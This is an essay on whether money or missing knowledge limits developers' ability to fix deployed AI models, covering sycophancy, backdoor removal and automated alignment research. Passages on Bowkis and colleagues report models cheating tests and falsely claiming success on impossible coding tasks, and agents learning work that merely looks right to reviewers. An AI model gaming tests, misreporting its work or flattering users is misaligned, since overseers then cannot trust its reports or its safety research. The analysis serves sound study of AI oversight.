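In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, the economist Nelson (2002) asked why computing and parts of medicine had advanced so quickly when schools had perhaps not become much better at teaching children in a century. Nelson accepted that money was "one obvious reason". Drug companies, for example, neglected some tropical diseases because they expected little profit from poor countries. But money couldn't explain why doctors had found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not for breast or prostate cancer, since a cure for either of those two would also have been very profitable.

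Nelson's main explanation was that researchers in some fields can run precise experiments and get clear, reliable results. Aircraft designers could learn a lot about a new design in a wind tunnel before building the full-sized plane. Teaching methods that succeeded in a laboratory school often failed elsewhere, partly because nobody could describe exactly what the successful teachers had done. He concluded that where understanding is weak, spending heavily to improve practice is "a likely waste of money", and that funders should first pay for research into the problem itself.

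People can sometimes solve a problem without knowing why the solution works. They learned that certain foods prevented scurvy long before anyone discovered vitamins, and any ship's crew could follow the instruction to drink lime juice. A rollback doesn't require an explanation either, so a developer can know how to correct a particular fault even if it understands very little about how its model works.

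Language models should be fairly easy to improve by Nelson's standard, because developers can experiment on exact copies. But laboratory results also have to hold in ordinary use, and it is much less certain that they do.

In *Under comprehension* (1989), the political scientist Giovanni Sartori argued that governments were attempting things they didn't know how to do, and that people neither admitted nor confronted this "know-how deficit". He pointed out that a reform can fail because its budget is too small, or because the people and procedures carrying it out are wrong for the job. A developer with 10,000 spare chips has the second problem if it uses them to train a model on a reward signal that favours flattery.

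Sartori also believed that reformers could have predicted most of the unwanted effects of their reforms if they had tried. This is less convincing, because he was mostly judging reforms whose results he already knew.

### Three rules for technological fixes

Nelson and the science policy researcher Daniel Sarewitz later proposed three rules for recognising problems that research can solve fairly quickly. They compared vaccination with teaching children to read, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. The last two columns of the table apply their rules to two AI corrections.

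| Rule | Vaccination | Teaching reading | Editing a known backdoor out of an image classifier | Retraining a chatbot to flatter less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technology itself contains most of what connects the problem to the solution | Yes | No: much depends on the teacher and the class | Yes: a clean image shows what the classifier should do | No: the right reply depends on the conversation |
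| People can judge the effect by clear criteria | Yes | No: no method has won lasting agreement | Yes: count the images that get the attacker's label | Only for obvious flattery |
| Researchers can improve a standard method that already exists | Yes, for more than two centuries | No | Yes | Partly: reinforcement learning is standard, but there is no standard recipe against flattery |

Vaccines work well even in a badly run health system because the vaccine itself provides so much of the solution. When a problem doesn't meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson advise funders to treat the work as basic research, with a significant chance of failure and no promise of quick results.

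People can still judge badly when they apply the rules. In *Three rules for technological fixes*, Hill reports that Sarewitz and Nelson used them to favour research on removing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Solar panels arguably satisfied all three rules at the time, and solar power has since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity.

### The doubled-budget test

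A simple way to tell the two limits apart is to ask what the developer would buy if its budget for corrections doubled. If it can name a purchase and the result it expects, it was probably short of money. If it can only propose trying more things without knowing what will work, the limit is mainly ignorance. If it could already have afforded the purchase, neither explanation fits, and the developer probably had little reason to make it.

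For example, the rail company might say that it would pay people to grade another 20,000 conversations, which would show whether false promises had fallen below 1 in 1,000. An answer such as "We would hire ten more engineers to work on trust" is too vague, because it leaves unclear what the money would buy and for what purpose.

A developer can pass this test by being wrongly confident. Scheall, in *Ignorance and the Incentive Structure confronting Policymakers*, calls policymakers "second-order ignorant" when they don't know whether they have the knowledge a goal requires. They may then believe they can achieve things they can't. Asking the developer to write down the expected result before spending the money helps, because repeated wrong predictions would expose the false confidence.

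### Noticing a failure and finding its cause

More money helps a developer notice a failure that somebody has already described, because the developer can grade more conversations, test more languages and hire more people to attack the system. But the developer first has to choose the right measure. If OpenAI had doubled the size of its A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update, it would only have become more certain that users liked the new version.

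Developers can also spend money on looking for failures that nobody has described, either by automatically comparing the old and new models' answers or by looking through conversations in which users became unhappy. But they don't know how many failures these methods miss, so they can't tell when they have spent enough.

Finding a cause depends heavily on whether the developer has the resources to rerun or retrain the model. Rerunning Grok with a line of its instructions deleted takes little computing power, but retraining a large model without one reward signal takes a lot. OpenAI reported no such retraining for the flattery or the goblins. The experiment's design is obvious, so the obstacle was probably the cost or low priority of the work.

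Experiments of this kind become impractical when a fault comes from several changes acting together, which OpenAI suspected was the cause of the flattery. Suppose an update combines ten changes. Removing each one separately takes ten extra training runs, and removing each pair takes another 45. Testing every combination takes 1,024 versions. No realistic budget covers that for a large model, so the developer is limited by not knowing which changes are likely to interact.

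The goblin habit took months to trace, but that is weak evidence of ignorance, because nobody treated it as urgent at first.

### Choosing a change and proving its effect

Ignorance of what works is most obvious when a developer has to choose how to change a model. Consistency training reduced reward hacking in research models but often increased sycophancy. In another research model, a few factual edits changed what it wrote about unrelated subjects. A developer with twice the budget could try more changes, but it couldn't look up which one to use for a particular fault.

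Developers know much more about how to prove that a fix works. They can pay for comparison groups, replays and repeated tests, although some are expensive. For instance, testing whether a fix still works after extensive reinforcement learning would require chips that the developer could otherwise use to train its next product or serve customers.

Some results take time however much a developer spends. Testing whether six months of using a chatbot makes people dependent on it takes at least six months. Recruiting twice as many people makes the result more precise but doesn't shorten the study.

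### What practitioners knew in 2023

Sometimes the people repairing a system lack operational knowledge that others in their field have. *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 18 people who built machine-learning systems for companies and public organisations. Each was asked to take over an imaginary model that recognised rooms for blind people, and to decide whether it was ready for use or needed fixing.

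The model had deliberate faults. Its training pictures came from the web and looked much more polished than the photographs its users would take. Some also contained misleading clues, such as televisions that appeared only in living rooms.

Most participants worked by trial and error, changing the model or its data and checking whether the results improved. Only three suggested testing an explanation first. One would have covered everything that wasn't white in a kitchen photograph to see whether the model became more confident that it was a kitchen. Balayn and colleagues thought such tests would probably be more efficient than retraining the model for every guess.

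Only six participants worried about errors nobody had looked for that the model would make with high confidence. Three quarters of the participants with more computer vision experience discussed searching for hidden faults only after the interviewer raised the subject. Participants also disagreed about when to stop. One wanted accuracy above 95% because blind people's safety was at stake, while another said he couldn't name an acceptable figure without knowing how hard the task was.

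The participants made little use of tools from research. Balayn and colleagues attributed this to participants not knowing about the tools and, for some, not having time to look for them. None had been taught a procedure for handling failures in any course they took. A week of instruction might have helped with that, but a bigger retraining budget would have done little.

These interviews are now mainly historical evidence. The participants worked on image and other classifiers, mostly outside the companies that build the leading chatbots. In interviews of about an hour, they described what they would do. OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins was far more systematic than most of what they described. The interviews are more relevant to a company like the rail operator, which may have only one or two people able to repair its chatbot.

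### Staff and spending

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic appear not to have published how many people they employ to correct released models or how much computing power this work gets, so outsiders can't compare that spending with what the companies spend on new products. Some corrections do use scarce resources. OpenAI's update for people in distress took clinicians' time, and the company gave up training time after the attack on Hugging Face.

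The best cost figures come from research. Chen and colleagues wrote that human researchers' time still limits progress on measurable failures, because someone has to propose each fix, train the model and check for side effects. They paid researchers $150 an hour, while an automated agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. At those rates, an idea cost $1,200 if a researcher used the full eight hours allowed. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips they used to train the models.

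The agents also did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction, so a lack of expert suggestions may not be the main limit for these failures. People still had to choose the benchmarks and check that those benchmarks measured the right thing. If automated research keeps improving, developers will probably be short of people to design good tests rather than people to invent fixes.

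### Can a developer buy the missing knowledge?

Someone could reasonably object that operational ignorance comes down to a shortage of money. A large enough budget would pay for experiments that show what works, and should eventually remove the ignorance. Results from the automated researchers support this view, because the researchers found useful fixes by making many cheap attempts and didn't need a theory of why models flatter or deceive.

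Scheall's account helps show where the objection holds. He uses "epistemic burden" for everything a person would have to learn to reach a goal deliberately. He separates this from the resources needed to learn it, which, unlike the burden, depend on the method. Extra money pays for more work, but it helps much less if people can't tell whether they are making progress. Chen and colleagues' agents could tell, because they received a score after every attempt.

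Many problems in AI safety don't come with such a score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next one is safe. They argue that the lack of a score could make automated research dangerously misleading even if the agents don't intend to sabotage it.

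They distinguish three kinds of research task. Some have clear criteria for success, such as writing the code for an experiment. Others lack clear criteria, but people can still judge them reliably, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The difficult tasks are those that have no clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. Deciding what a good score on an honesty test implies about a much more capable model may be one of these.

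If developers train agents to win human approval on such tasks, the agents will learn to produce work that looks right. Training will discourage the mistakes reviewers catch, so those that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make errors that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested what the test is about.

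Adding more agents may not help, because agents built from the same model tend to share its mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is $0.2^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten rely on one assumption, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false and misleads every study, the chance is at least 1 in 20. A developer that overlooked the shared assumption would be far too confident that the model was safe, and paying for ten more studies of the same kind would make it more overconfident.

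Bowkis and colleagues predict that automated research will contain more hidden errors than human research, but they didn't test this. They cite signs that current models misrepresent their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Those tasks were designed to elicit this behavior, so the rates don't show how often agents mislead people in ordinary research. The false claims were also easy to detect because nobody could have completed the tasks.

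Human researchers make lasting mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments helped persuade them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues reply that there may not be time to correct such mistakes in AI safety, because a developer that wrongly believes a model is safe could release it and cause a catastrophe before anyone finds the error.

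Their reply is persuasive for catastrophic failures but much less persuasive for most faults in today's chatbots, because if a fix for goblins or false refund promises doesn't work, users will complain and the developer can try again. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction and cite it as one reason for choosing failures that benchmarks can measure. The success of their agents therefore does not contradict Bowkis and colleagues' warning.

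A single fault can involve both kinds of task. Agents could probably find a way to stop a chatbot from calling every business plan brilliant, because graders can recognise that. They would have more trouble with flattery subtle enough to please both the user and the grader, and with a larger budget they might only train the chatbot to flatter more skilfully.

Bowkis and colleagues also include dividing money between research directions among the tasks that people judge badly. This is a problem for the doubled-budget test, because a developer may confidently name a purchase that turns out years later to have been a poor choice. Anthropic, which has published research on automated fixes, describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging".

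Money could still fund useful tests. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of finished research projects whose results appeared after the agents' training data ended. The agents would continue the work, and researchers could compare their conclusions with the original project's findings. Funding this would follow Nelson's advice to pay for understanding before large-scale improvement, and the results would show how far developers can trust agents on harder questions.

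### Incentives as a separate limit

Some of the missing evidence about deployed systems would have cost very little to gather and required no new knowledge. Examples are counts of how often Codex mentions goblins with and without its special instruction, and the results of xAI's retest of Grok. OpenAI and xAI may already have these figures, but more funding wouldn't lead them to publish the results.

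A company has little to gain from announcing that a repair only half worked. Customers may compare the company unfavourably with a competitor that published nothing, and the result might later be used against it in court. Commercial pressure can also affect the repair. When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, delaying the release would have helped more than a larger research budget.

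Scheall argues that ignorance affects incentives too. Other things being equal, he expects policymakers to pursue goals they know how to reach, and sometimes to pretend to pursue harder ones. Developers may behave similarly. An engineer knows how to add a filter or an instruction and can announce it the same day, whereas retraining may take weeks and have effects nobody can predict.

Scheall's argument is conceptual and not based on data. A reviewer objected that politicians often seem eager to take on enormous tasks, such as reforming health care. Scheall replied that the resulting policies aimed at less than the public had wanted and were really public relations. If an ambitious attempt can always count as pretence, it is hard to see what evidence would prove him wrong.

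He is more convincing when he says that people can want a result without knowing how to achieve it. Over time, though, a strong incentive can lead a company to fund the research it lacks. If a regulator required OpenAI to prove that a new model flattered users less, the company could probably report a rate of obvious flattery within weeks. But it would have to develop a way to measure flattery that users don't notice before it could report a rate for that.
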